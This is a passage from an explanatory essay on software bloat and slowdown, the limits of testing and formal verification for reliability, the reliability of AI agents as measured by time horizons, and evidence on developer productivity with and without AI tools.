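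The estimate then depends on h. Hennessy and Patterson's rates for single processors, 52% a year until 2003 and 23% after that, imply that the new computer was about eight times faster. Office and Windows together would then have needed 16 times as much computation for the same task, an increase of almost 50% a year. But OSNews (2008) quotes Kennedy as writing that the new software used "nearly three times as much processing power". If he meant computation per task, the task would have taken twice as long only if the 2007 computer was about 1.5 times faster than the old one. That is far below eight, so either one of his figures is wrong or he was measuring something else.

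His other claim, that memory use had grown more than 12-fold, is hard to check because the answer depends on how one counts. Readers discussing an earlier version of the article in OSNews' *What Intel giveth, Microsoft taketh away* looked up how much memory Word 2007 was using on their own computers. They reported 8 to 48 megabytes on Windows Vista and about 65 on the older Windows XP. One reader suggested that Vista was just counting some of the memory elsewhere.

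Kennedy's reputation collapsed in February 2010, when it emerged that he had posed as "Craig Barth", chief technology officer of Devil Mountain Software. A Computerworld reporter, who describes the discovery in IT World Canada's *Windows metrics source lies about identity*, had been interviewing "Barth" about the performance of Windows for more than two years. Kennedy admitted the deception but insisted that his data were genuine. Computerworld left its articles online with a warning, reproduced in Computerwoche's *NOTE* (2010), that the credibility of his statements was in question. Dignan's *Fake Windows Expert Unmasked* reported that a prominent company Kennedy had named as a customer said it did not use his software. InfoWorld cut its ties with him, although Daring Fireball's *Kennedy Unapologetic* (2010) quotes him as saying that he resigned.

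The scandal began with a later claim about memory in Windows 7, and none of these reports shows that he invented the Office results. But he ran the Office comparison with his own test script, and he had deceived the publications that relied on him, so his figures shouldn't count for much without independent support.

OooNinja's *Benchmarking Microsoft Word 95-2007* (2008), a blog post published three months after the InfoWorld article, compared six versions of Word on a three-year-old PC running Windows XP. A script started the program, opened a document, scrolled through it, saved it and closed everything, 150 times for each version. Right after the computer restarted, the sequence took 7.05 seconds in Word 2003 and 16.12 seconds in Word 2007. On later runs, when the files were already in memory, it took 6.17 and 12.13 seconds.

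Word therefore slowed down by a factor of 2.0 to 2.3 in four years. At Hennessy and Patterson's growth rate of 23% a year, processors became about 2.3 times faster over the same period. A customer who bought a new computer along with the new Word would have had roughly the same speed as before, whereas Kennedy claimed it would be half. Both results could be right, because Kennedy's figure also includes the move to Vista, which the blogger deliberately left out.

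Much of the slowdown came from the .docx format, introduced in Word 2007. It takes less disk space but has to be decompressed and interpreted, and documents took two and a half to four times as long to open. Speed had changed much less between earlier versions. A reader noticed that Word even got slightly faster between 1997 and 2003, and the blogger agreed that Wirth's law describes a tendency with exceptions. People who bought new computers in those years kept most of the extra speed.

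### How much memory and data programs need

Vendors publish their software's hardware requirements, so these are easier to find than running times. Coding Horror's *Have You Ever Been Windows Experienced?* compares Windows XP, from 2001, with Vista, from 2007. The minimum memory rose from 64 to 512 megabytes, the minimum processor speed from 233 to 800 megahertz, and the disk space from 1.5 to 15 gigabytes. The memory requirement grew eightfold in six years, which is a doubling every two years, the same rate as Moore's law.

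Larus found the same pattern across Windows versions from the early 1990s to Vista. The recommended processor and memory grew at about the rate of transistor counts, while the number of lines of code grew much more slowly. He suggested that Microsoft's developers wanted to require powerful machines, while its marketing department wanted to sell to people with weak ones. The result fits the other saying Wirth quoted, about software filling the available memory, better than it fits Wirth's law. If requirements grow exactly as fast as hardware, the speed users experience stays the same.

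Web pages have also grown. HTTP Archive's *Page Weight*, a chapter in a yearly survey of millions of websites, reports that the median home page sent to a phone grew from 845 kilobytes in July 2015 to about 2.56 megabytes in 2025. That is a threefold increase, or 12% a year. (The chapter also gives 2,362 kilobytes for phones in 2025, but its growth rates show that this is the 2024 figure.) The median home page for desktop computers roughly doubled, to 2.86 megabytes.

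The median home page on a phone has 911 kilobytes of images, 632 of JavaScript (the code that makes a page interactive), and 22 of text and structure. JavaScript slows a page more than its size alone would, because the phone also has to interpret and run it, which can freeze the screen of a cheap phone for several seconds. The median page also includes about 250 kilobytes of JavaScript, measured after decompression, that it never uses.

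Heavier web pages load more slowly, but by much less than their size suggests. *Total page weight and the Core Web Vitals* (Karel, 2026), by a web performance consultant, compared sites using times recorded on visitors' phones. The largest item on the screen typically appeared after 1.3 seconds on sites with pages under 1.2 megabytes, and after 1.8 seconds on sites with pages over 5 megabytes. The wait was about 40% longer for more than four times the data. A third of that difference came before the first byte reached the phone, so slow servers were partly responsible. Browsers fetch the most important parts of a page first, and since about 2008 the leading ones have compiled JavaScript into machine instructions as it runs, much as PyPy does for Python.

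### Why old and new programs are hard to compare

In *Moore's law and software bloat*, the mathematician Cook (2008) took the pessimistic view, citing a comparison of a 1986 Macintosh and a 2007 PC on everyday tasks such as starting up, launching Word, opening a file, and searching and replacing text. The Macintosh came out slightly ahead. Six years later he added that applications were opening faster, although processors had hardly improved. He wondered whether vendors had begun to take bloat seriously once they could no longer count on faster chips to hide it.

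Solid-state disks are a simpler explanation. They have no moving parts and can fetch scattered data far faster than a spinning disk, and one of Cook's readers credited them for a new laptop's quick start. In the tests of Word, Word 2007 took 1.57 seconds to start when it had to read its files from the disk, but 0.45 seconds when they were already in memory. Reading from the disk therefore took 71% of the time, and a disk that took no time to read would have made the program start three and a half times as fast with no change to the code.

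New programs also do more. The first IBM PC had 4 kilobytes of memory for its display, which showed 25 lines of single-colour text. By 2008 even a cheap computer displayed about 1.3 million dots in full colour, needing roughly 1,300 times as much memory per image. Larus was writing in a version of Word that checked his spelling and grammar as he typed, and he said he cringed when he had to use an editor that didn't. Many people with poor sight could not use a computer without software that reads the screen aloud or enlarges it. Another of Cook's readers recalled that the Macintosh of 1986 would often freeze completely, which a speed test doesn't measure.

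None of this refutes Wirth's complaint that each customer uses very few of the features. Larus repeats a story that Microsoft studied how people used Office and found that any one person might use only 10% of its features, but that users collectively used all of them. If so, Microsoft can't remove any feature without annoying some users.

### Who pays for slow programs

Larus describes a cycle in which everyone acts sensibly. Faster processors let companies add features, which takes larger teams. Larger teams need programming languages that prevent mistakes and make code easier to reuse. These languages make programs slower, so customers want faster processors. He wrote the same program, which only prints a greeting, in C and in C#, a more modern language. The C# version took about five times as much memory, but he thought this was justified by a system that makes programming quicker and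 less error-prone.

Bloat also costs less as hardware improves. A reader of Cook's post cited the argument that Excel had become cheaper to store since 1993, because disk prices fell faster than the program grew. On this view, careful optimization is the real waste, because it uses expensive programmer time to save computing that costs almost nothing.

The argument is sound for a program with few users. Suppose two weeks of a programmer's time would save each user one second per working day. With a thousand users, that saves about 69 hours a year, so it takes a little over a year to save as much time as the programmer spent. With a million users, it saves 69,000 hours a year, or about 35 working years. But the company benefits only if customers choose its product because it is faster.

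Customers often can't avoid programs that use a lot of memory. They may need the program their colleagues use, and they can't easily see beforehand how much memory it will take. HTTP Archive points out that heavy pages are worst for users with weak phones or metered data. At its example price of 15 cents per megabyte for someone without a data plan, the median phone home page costs 38 cents to open. Developers rarely meet these users, and they seldom experience the problem themselves because they tend to have good computers and fast connections.

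Companies have some reasons to keep their web pages fast. Google considers loading speed when ranking search results, and slow pages tend to get fewer visitors. But advertising and tracking scripts earn money for publishers, and the median home page still grew by about 8% in the year to 2025.

Publishing measurements of delay can lead programmers to reduce it. Before Luu tested terminals, public tests measured only how much text they could display per second, and programmers worked on improving that. After he published the delays, some programmers found and removed unnecessary queues in their own programs. He also reports that Apple has long optimized for the whole delay users experience, while companies that make chips for other phones aim for high scores on standard processor tests. Apple sells the finished phone, so it loses customers if any part of the phone is slow to respond.

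### The memory shortage of 2026

If companies write wasteful programs because hardware is cheap, they should write leaner ones when it becomes expensive. The 2026 shortage of memory chips tests this idea. AI companies have bought so much memory for their data centres that prices for phones and computers have risen sharply. Ghedin (2026), in *8 GB é suficiente para todo mundo* ("8 GB is enough for everyone"), sees more efficient software as a possible benefit of the shortage.

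Google has made the clearest response to the memory shortage. In August it announced limits on how much memory Android apps may use, and gave developers until February 2027 to comply. According to Slashdot's *AI's Memory Crunch Is Coming For Android Apps* (2026), the shortage could leave cheaper phones with less memory than before. One limit applies to bitmaps, the uncompressed form in which a device holds an image. Bitmaps are an obvious target because a 200-kilobyte image download can take up 5 megabytes of memory once unpacked.

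The evidence is weaker for ordinary computers. Huculak (2026) writes in *Software companies have a RAM problem* that Microsoft, Discord and others are finally paying attention to memory use. But he says only that rising prices could speed this up, so the shortage may not have started it.

Google's rules fit the economic argument well, including its point about who bears the burden of bloat. An app's developer loses little if the app fills a customer's phone, but Google depends on cheap Android phones working properly, so it has a reason to make developers use less memory. The results will not be clear until after the deadline, and even then a smaller app will not necessarily be more efficient. Developers can get under a memory limit by removing features, showing blurrier images, or reloading data each time the user returns to the app, which would make people wait.

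## Why faster machines do not make software reliable

A faster computer can make an inefficient program tolerable, but it does not fix a program's errors, so a faulty program still gives the same wrong answers. Faster machines improve reliability mainly by letting developers run more tests before release, and the benefit is small because the number of possible cases is so large.

### Trying every case

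To find every fault by testing alone, developers would have to run a program on every possible case. Each bit of input or memory can be 0 or 1, so every added bit doubles the number of cases. A thousandfold increase in speed is about ten doublings, so it lets developers cover only about ten more bits in the same time.

A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. A machine that tested a billion of them a second would need 585 years to test them all, and a machine a thousand times faster would need seven months. If the programmer then switched to 64-bit numbers, the faster machine would need about ten billion billion years.

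Testers try a typical example of each kind of input and a few extremes, which usually works because most similar inputs behave alike. An engineer who has loaded a bridge with forty tonnes can assume that it will hold thirty, but a tester can't be as sure about untested inputs, because one condition in the code can make a program treat a single input differently from its neighbours. This is one source of the brittleness that Lanier complained about.

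Extra computing power does find bugs. Fuzzers are programs that feed many variations of an input to other software and watch for crashes. By May 2025, one Google service had used them to find more than 50,000 bugs in open-source projects. But Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk, who ran fuzzers on nearly 300 programs, reported in 2020 that the returns diminish steeply. Doubling the number of machines finds the same bugs in half the time, but each additional bug found in the same time may require doubling the number again.

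### How long a test has to last

Since exhaustive testing is impossible, engineers can try to show that failures are rare. If a program fails at random λ times an hour on average, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). This drops to 5% when λt is about 3. After t hours without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/t per hour.

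For faults that could destroy an airliner, the usual target is less than one failure per billion flight hours. Showing by testing that a system meets this target takes about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years on one machine. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated that a system that just meets a requirement of one failure per billion ten-hour missions would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

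Cheap computing has weakened this argument. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system. If a company could simulate one at a thousand times its real speed on each of a thousand servers, it would complete three billion hours of testing in about four months. But the 3/t bound would apply to real flights only if the simulated inputs occurred in the same proportions as in service, including combinations of weather, broken parts and pilot actions that nobody had thought of. Something would also have to judge whether each output was correct, which can take longer than producing it. Any change to the program would restart the count of hours.

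Some systems are quicker to test. By the same calculation, a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each would need only 1.3 years of testing. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) also argues that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood) concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

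Fixing bugs during the test has limited benefit. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which researchers repaired a program each time it failed. The program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the failure rate about fourfold, so the next bug took about four times as long to find. Reaching the airliner standard would take 23 repairs, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). On this trend, a test machine a thousand times faster would find only about five more bugs in the same time.

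Engineers guard against broken hardware by running three computers and using the majority result. Three copies of one program would all make the same mistake, so separate teams can write separate versions. If each version failed on one input in a million, and the failures were independent, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether failures are independent by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because different programmers find the same cases difficult. Separate versions may still be worth having, but multiplying their failure rates does not give a reliable estimate of how often they will fail together.

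### Two outages caused by unexpected files

On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals. The update contained a rule that used 21 fields, but the program reading it supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the last field, so the program had never tried to read a 21st value, and the tests had missed the mismatch for the same reason. The new rule made the program read past the end of its data. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not run long enough to receive the correction, and people had to repair them by hand.

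Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. A change to database permissions filled a file with duplicate entries. The program that read the file had room for 200 entries and normally used about 60. When the file exceeded the limit, the program stopped, and many websites were unavailable for around three hours.

Neither company was short of computing power, and more machines would have failed the same way because they would have run the same code. A damaged disk usually affects one computer, whereas a software fault can stop millions within minutes, and more so now that companies can distribute updates so quickly. CrowdStrike later began releasing such updates in stages so that a bad one would reach fewer computers before anyone noticed.

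### Whether defects have become more common

The evidence on how software defects have changed over time is poor. No standard test measures software reliability the way SPECint measures processor speed. Companies choose which failures to describe in public, and few publish how many hours their programs ran without failing.

In one of the better comparisons, Nicolas Palix and colleagues used an automatic tool to look for the same kinds of mistake in versions of Linux released from late 2003 to early 2010. The code more than doubled in size, but the number of faults per line fell. Programmers made real progress, but users did not necessarily meet fewer faults, because a program that doubles in size while its faults per line halve has as many faults as before.

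Larger programs contain more defects in total, but researchers dispute whether they contain more per line. In a study of a telephone system at Ericsson, Norman Fenton and Niclas Ohlsson found that a module's size explained little about its defect density. They also found that the modules with the most faults in testing tended to have few in service, so a high defect count in testing can mean that testers looked carefully.

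Counts of security flaws have the same weakness. The main public list gained about 29,000 entries in 2023 and 40,000 in 2024. Part of the increase came from Linux developers, who began assigning entries themselves in 2024 and added thousands.

Manny Lehman, who studied the growth of an IBM operating system in the 1970s, proposed several laws of software evolution. A program in use must keep changing or become less satisfactory, and each change makes it more complex unless someone works to simplify it. He later added that a program's quality will seem to decline unless people keep adapting it to its surroundings. These generalizations are useful, but their "unless" clauses make them hard to refute. In Linux, for example, the average function became simpler as the whole system grew, which could mean either that the law of complexity failed or that developers worked to simplify the code.

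### Where software is reliable

Airliner software is the best evidence that software can be reliable. Its makers trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and test every condition in the most critical parts. Investigators have rarely, if ever, blamed an airliner crash on code that departed from its requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the software pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor, as its designers had specified.

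Even this record cannot confirm the target of one failure per billion hours. A fleet that flew 100 million hours without a software failure would support an upper bound of three failures per 100 million hours, which is 30 times the target. Confidence in such systems therefore depends partly on how carefully people built them.

Using a safer programming language is an easier way to make software more reliable. In C and C++, a program can read or write memory outside the data it is supposed to use, as CrowdStrike's did, and attackers can often exploit this. Memory-safe languages prevent most such errors. Java does so partly with checks while the program runs. Faster machines have made this extra work practical, and so have indirectly made software safer. Rust, a newer language, does most of its checking before the program runs, so it loses little speed.

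Google has written much of Android's new code in memory-safe languages since 2019. Memory errors accounted for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 35% in 2022, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. Google did not have to rewrite the old code, because developers gradually find its worst flaws. Google estimated that five-year-old code has between a third and a seventh as many vulnerabilities per line as new code.

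The share of memory vulnerabilities fell partly because other vulnerabilities increased. The number of memory vulnerabilities did fall, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, but the published shares imply that other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 to about 160. Some of that rise may reflect more searching, but a memory-safe language does not stop a programmer from giving the wrong person access to a file. The Cloudflare program was also written in Rust. It stopped instead of reading the wrong memory, which protected its data but left the websites unavailable.

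### Proving that code is correct

Formal verification is mathematical proof that code meets a specification, a precise statement of what it should do. For a sorting program, the specification might require that the output contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. A proof could show that after each step one more item is in its correct place, so the whole list is in order at the end. Unlike a test, the proof covers lists of every length. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms that each step of the proof follows logically.

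Two early successes were CompCert, a compiler for the language C, and seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof language Rocq. Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of C, or around 435 lines per person-year.

Testing had found 16 defects in seL4, and verification found another 144. Researchers in Utah tested CompCert with a tool that had found hundreds of bugs in other compilers. After six processor-years, they had found no program that CompCert's verified parts miscompiled.

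Few developers followed, though. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives three reasons: some older languages have no verification tools, existing tools are expensive to use, and people may not adopt the verified program. Maintaining the proofs takes further work. Microsoft found thousands of defects with Z3, a program related to the SAT solvers described earlier. But according to slides from Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof checker, minor edits to the code broke Z3's automatic proofs of whole programs.

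AI has greatly reduced the labour of writing proofs. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs. This is far more software than the seL4 team covered, but the proofs establish much less about it. The seL4 proof shows that the code does everything its specification describes. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs using a certain library cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size, but the library could still return wrong answers.

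Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* gives a better idea of the labour saved on one task. AI models translated 1,276 statements from a textbook on logic and programming and proved the translations faithful, completing 97% without help. People then spent about two days on six very difficult statements, and the models finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimated that the whole job would otherwise have taken three person-months, roughly 30 times as much human work. The task suited AI unusually well because a tool could generate each specification from the original statement.

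For most software, people still have to decide what to prove. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an earlier account by the verification company Galois, describes Claude completing many complex steps but needing an expert to manage the project. Claude has since become much better at long proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports a complete machine-checked proof in 11 days. But that theorem can be stated in one line and mathematicians agree on what it means, while nobody has written a complete specification of a word processor.

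Proofs also depend on assumptions about what lies outside them. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code were correct. A proof about a program's results generally does not cover its timing, so it would not rule out an attack through a processor flaw like Spectre. Proof checkers can also have bugs, so Lean's developers compare several independent ones. Even a valid proof that the 737 MAX software met its specification would not have made the aircraft safe, because the specification itself was flawed.

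### How reliable AI agents are

AI agents, models that use a computer to carry out tasks over many steps, fail less predictably than ordinary programs. The usual measure of their ability is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for eight hours.

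*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours with 50% success in its November 2026 results. Few employers would accept a 50% failure rate, and Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple way to estimate the horizon at other success rates. The method assumes that a task consists of many steps, that a mistake in any step ruins the task, and that the agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of human working time. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The horizon for a success rate p is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(p)/ln(0.5).

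For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, this gives a horizon of about 9 hours at 80% success and 23 minutes at 99%. Each further "nine" of reliability divides the horizon by about ten, so at 99.9% success the agent could handle tasks of up to just over two minutes.

Measured horizons at 80% success are shorter than the model's prediction of 32% of the horizon at 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 25%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5 horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 18%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) implies horizons of about 12 hours and a little over one hour for Claude Opus 4.6, a ratio of roughly 10%.

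These ratios do not necessarily mean that newer models are less steady. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, and an occasional failure on a very easy task flattens the curve, which shortens the 80% horizon and lengthens the 50% one. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so equal ratios can represent different gaps in ability.

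Ord has since revised his model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts that the failure rate probably isn't constant during a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the rate is constant if the parameter k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is less than 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, and Ord puts the typical value at about 0.6. Humans had a k of about 0.37, perhaps because they are better at noticing and correcting their mistakes.

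The table shows how much the choice of curve matters for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours.

| Assumption about failures | Horizon at 80% | Horizon at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| METR's curve, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio | 6.9 hours | 17 minutes |
| Weibull curve, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds |
| METR's curve, with Claude Opus 4.6's ratio | about 2.7 hours | under a minute |

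Existing data can't show which row is right. Hamilton found that Weibull curves and METR's curves fit about equally well, because they differ mainly at very high and very low success rates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Butler and Finelli's problem therefore also arises at a far lower standard of reliability.

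The 50% horizons are uncertain too. Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way but would hardly change how fast they grow.

METR's tasks also tend to be cleaner than ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate how their models perform on the companies' own work. For the same models at 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as the one estimated from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. The extrapolation is Naam's reconstruction, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible or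 badly described, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) offers similar evidence. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

More computing power can make agents more reliable if there is a way to check which answers are correct. If an agent succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, it has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts. But real failures are not independent. On tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Unlimited attempts would therefore have raised its success rate to about two-thirds. This pattern also suggests that the apparent fall in failure rates during a task may come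 partly from mixing easy tasks with hard ones, a possibility Ord raised in his first paper.

Formal proofs suit unreliable agents because the checker rejects any argument that contains a mistake. Claude's failed attempts used computing time but did not produce false proofs. Many other tasks have no such check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which METR asked models to design new tests of AI. METR's staff had to read the designs to judge them, and found none useful.

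## How fast software is becoming easier to build

Frederick Brooks, who had managed development of a large IBM operating system, argued in *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) that the hard part of making software is deciding what it should do. That decision has to come before anyone can test a program or prove it correct. He predicted that no single development would improve productivity, reliability or simplicity even tenfold within ten years. His essay is still the best-known argument for expecting developer productivity to grow much more slowly than hardware speed, and AI agents that write code are its toughest test so far.

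### Essential and accidental difficulty

Brooks called a difficulty essential if it comes from the ideas in the program: what data it handles, how the parts depend on each other, and what should happen in each case. He called a difficulty accidental if it comes only from expressing those ideas in a programming language and fitting them to a machine. In a payroll program, deciding how to handle an employee who changes jobs mid-month is an essential difficulty, while managing the computer's memory is an accidental one.

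Much of the essential difficulty is arbitrary. Physicists can hope to find a simple law behind a complicated phenomenon, but programmers must follow the rules of tax offices and the formats of other programs, which differ only because different people designed them. Lanier later made a very similar argument about interfaces. Software also has few repeated parts, because programmers turn anything repeated into a single routine. A larger program therefore contains more different things to understand, whereas a larger memory chip mostly contains more copies of the same thing.

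Brooks thought the big gains of the past had come from removing accidental difficulties. High-level languages, which spare programmers the details of the machine, had raised productivity at least fivefold by most estimates. Time-sharing let many people use one computer interactively, so they no longer forgot what they were doing while waiting for results. But cutting response time below about a tenth of a second brings no further benefit. By 1986 Brooks believed that programmers would still spend most of the day thinking even if their machines were ten times faster.

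His argument depends on some simple arithmetic. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster, then

total gain = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, applied to people instead of processor cores. If accidental difficulties take up 50% of the work, removing them completely only doubles productivity. If they take up 80% and that part becomes ten times faster, the gain is 3.6-fold. A tenfold gain is possible only if they take up more than 90%, and at 95% that part would have to become 19 times faster. Brooks believed the share was well below 90%, but he hadn't measured it.

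### Replies to Brooks

The programmer Brad Cox disagreed with Brooks's essay so strongly that he founded a company based on his objection, as he explains in a note to his copy. He wanted programmers to build software from parts that they could buy and sell as property. Brooks thought the mass market for software was the most important long-run trend in the field, because a program with n users in effect multiplies its developers' productivity by n. But customers have to accept the same program. According to Brooks, a company with a $2 million computer in 1960 felt it could afford another $250,000 for its own payroll program. By the 1980s, a company with a $50,000 computer bought a standard package and changed its payroll procedures to fit.

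In *Out of the Tar Pit* (2006), Ben Moseley and Peter Marks disputed the share, arguing that most of the complexity in large systems has nothing to do with the users' problem. If so, better tools could remove much more of it. Dan Luu, who measured the keyboard delays described earlier, has pointed out that the formula assumes programmers keep doing the same tasks. Better tools also lead people to attempt work that nobody would have considered before.

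These are good reasons to doubt that Brooks found a permanent limit. But his actual forecast did well, since no single tool clearly made programmers ten times as productive in the following decade.

Brooks also doubted that AI would help much, because the hard thing is "deciding what to say, not saying it". He was writing about programs that recognized speech or followed rules collected from experts. Customers can use a language model to work out what they want, find cases they forgot, and produce a first version to try. Brooks considered such prototypes one of the most promising ways to reduce the essential difficulty, since customers can't specify a complicated program completely until they have used some version of it. The formula still applies, but f is now the share of the work that AI can speed up, which includes some essential work.

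### Kurzweil's six-year doubling

Kurzweil estimated in his Edge essay that software productivity doubles every six years, which is 12% a year, or 18-fold over 25 years. That rate is compatible with Brooks's forecast, because productivity would grow 3.2-fold in a decade and take 20 years to grow tenfold. Like Kurzweil, Brooks thought that software lagged far behind hardware, and he estimated that the price-performance of hardware had improved a million-fold in 30 years.

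Long-run project data support steady improvement in productivity but don't establish a particular rate. Rahul Premraj and colleagues (2005) studied more than 600 projects that Finnish companies had recorded since 1978. Productivity rose considerably over the period, but more slowly after 1990, and it varied widely between companies and industries. The companies were not a random sample, and a few unusual projects can shift the average for a given year.

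The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has recorded large falls in the price of packaged software. These may reflect programs taking less labour to build, but the maker of a package can also cut its price because it has more customers, as in Kurzweil's speech recognition example.

Many companies write software for their own use, so it has no market price. When the bureau began to count software as investment in 1999, it estimated the price of these programs from programmers' pay and other costs. If pay rises by 3%, such an index rises by 3% even if programmers also become 10% more productive. For custom software bought from outside suppliers, the bureau used a weighted average in which this cost index counted for three-quarters. Economists who use these indices to measure developer productivity will mostly reproduce the built-in assumption that productivity did not change.

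### Why output is hard to count

Measuring productivity in lines of code can make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose a program takes 10,000 lines and 20 months of labour in a low-level language, or 2,000 lines and 8 months in a high-level one. The high-level version takes 60% less labour, but its programmers produce only 250 lines per month of labour instead of 500. A programmer who spends a week replacing 5,000 tangled lines with 500 clear ones has negative output by this measure. Lines are an even worse measure when programmers use AI, which can produce thousands of them in minutes.

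In 1979 Allan Albrecht of IBM proposed counting function points instead. An analyst counts the inputs, outputs, queries and files that users can recognize, weights each by its complexity, and adds up the weights. The total doesn't depend on the programming language. But the weights involve judgement, and in a field experiment by Chris Kemerer, two trained people's counts typically differed by about 12%.

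Function points also don't measure difficulty that users can't see. A program that reads a chess position and prints a move has one input and one output, however well it plays. A company that spends a year making its program faster or more reliable may add no function points. Function points work best for comparing similar business systems, as Albrecht intended, and poorly for comparing software from 1980 with software from 2026.

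### Trials of AI assistance

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by timing people on tasks with and without a new tool. In an early experiment, developers using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, wrote a small web server 56% faster than those without it. Everyone wrote the same short program from scratch, so the task suited AI unusually well.

METR, the nonprofit that also measures time horizons, chose a harder setting for its trial in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, who listed 246 real tasks they needed to do. METR then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When they could use AI, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%, as restated in METR 2026).

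The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. The trial shows that programmers can be badly wrong about their own speed, which makes surveys and impressions like Kurzweil's hard to trust. It doesn't show that AI slowed down programmers in general, because these developers knew their own projects so well that the AI could add little to what they knew, and they rejected or reworked much of what it produced.

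METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but the results suggest an improvement since the first trial.

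The second trial was harder to run because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One participant avoided tasks that took 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A few such omissions can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI but two with it. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, so AI nearly doubles the developer's speed. If the developer leaves out the long task, the trial will show no gain.

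*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found signs of this pattern even among the tasks developers submitted. AI made tasks 6% faster overall, but 12% faster where developers had predicted a large benefit. That difference is too small to show how much the missing tasks would have added. METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound for these developers and only weak evidence of the size of the gain.

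Some participants also worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. Others said that the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. Some did not finish the tasks they had to do without AI. METR is considering shorter and more intensive trials, or assigning each person to work entirely with or without AI.

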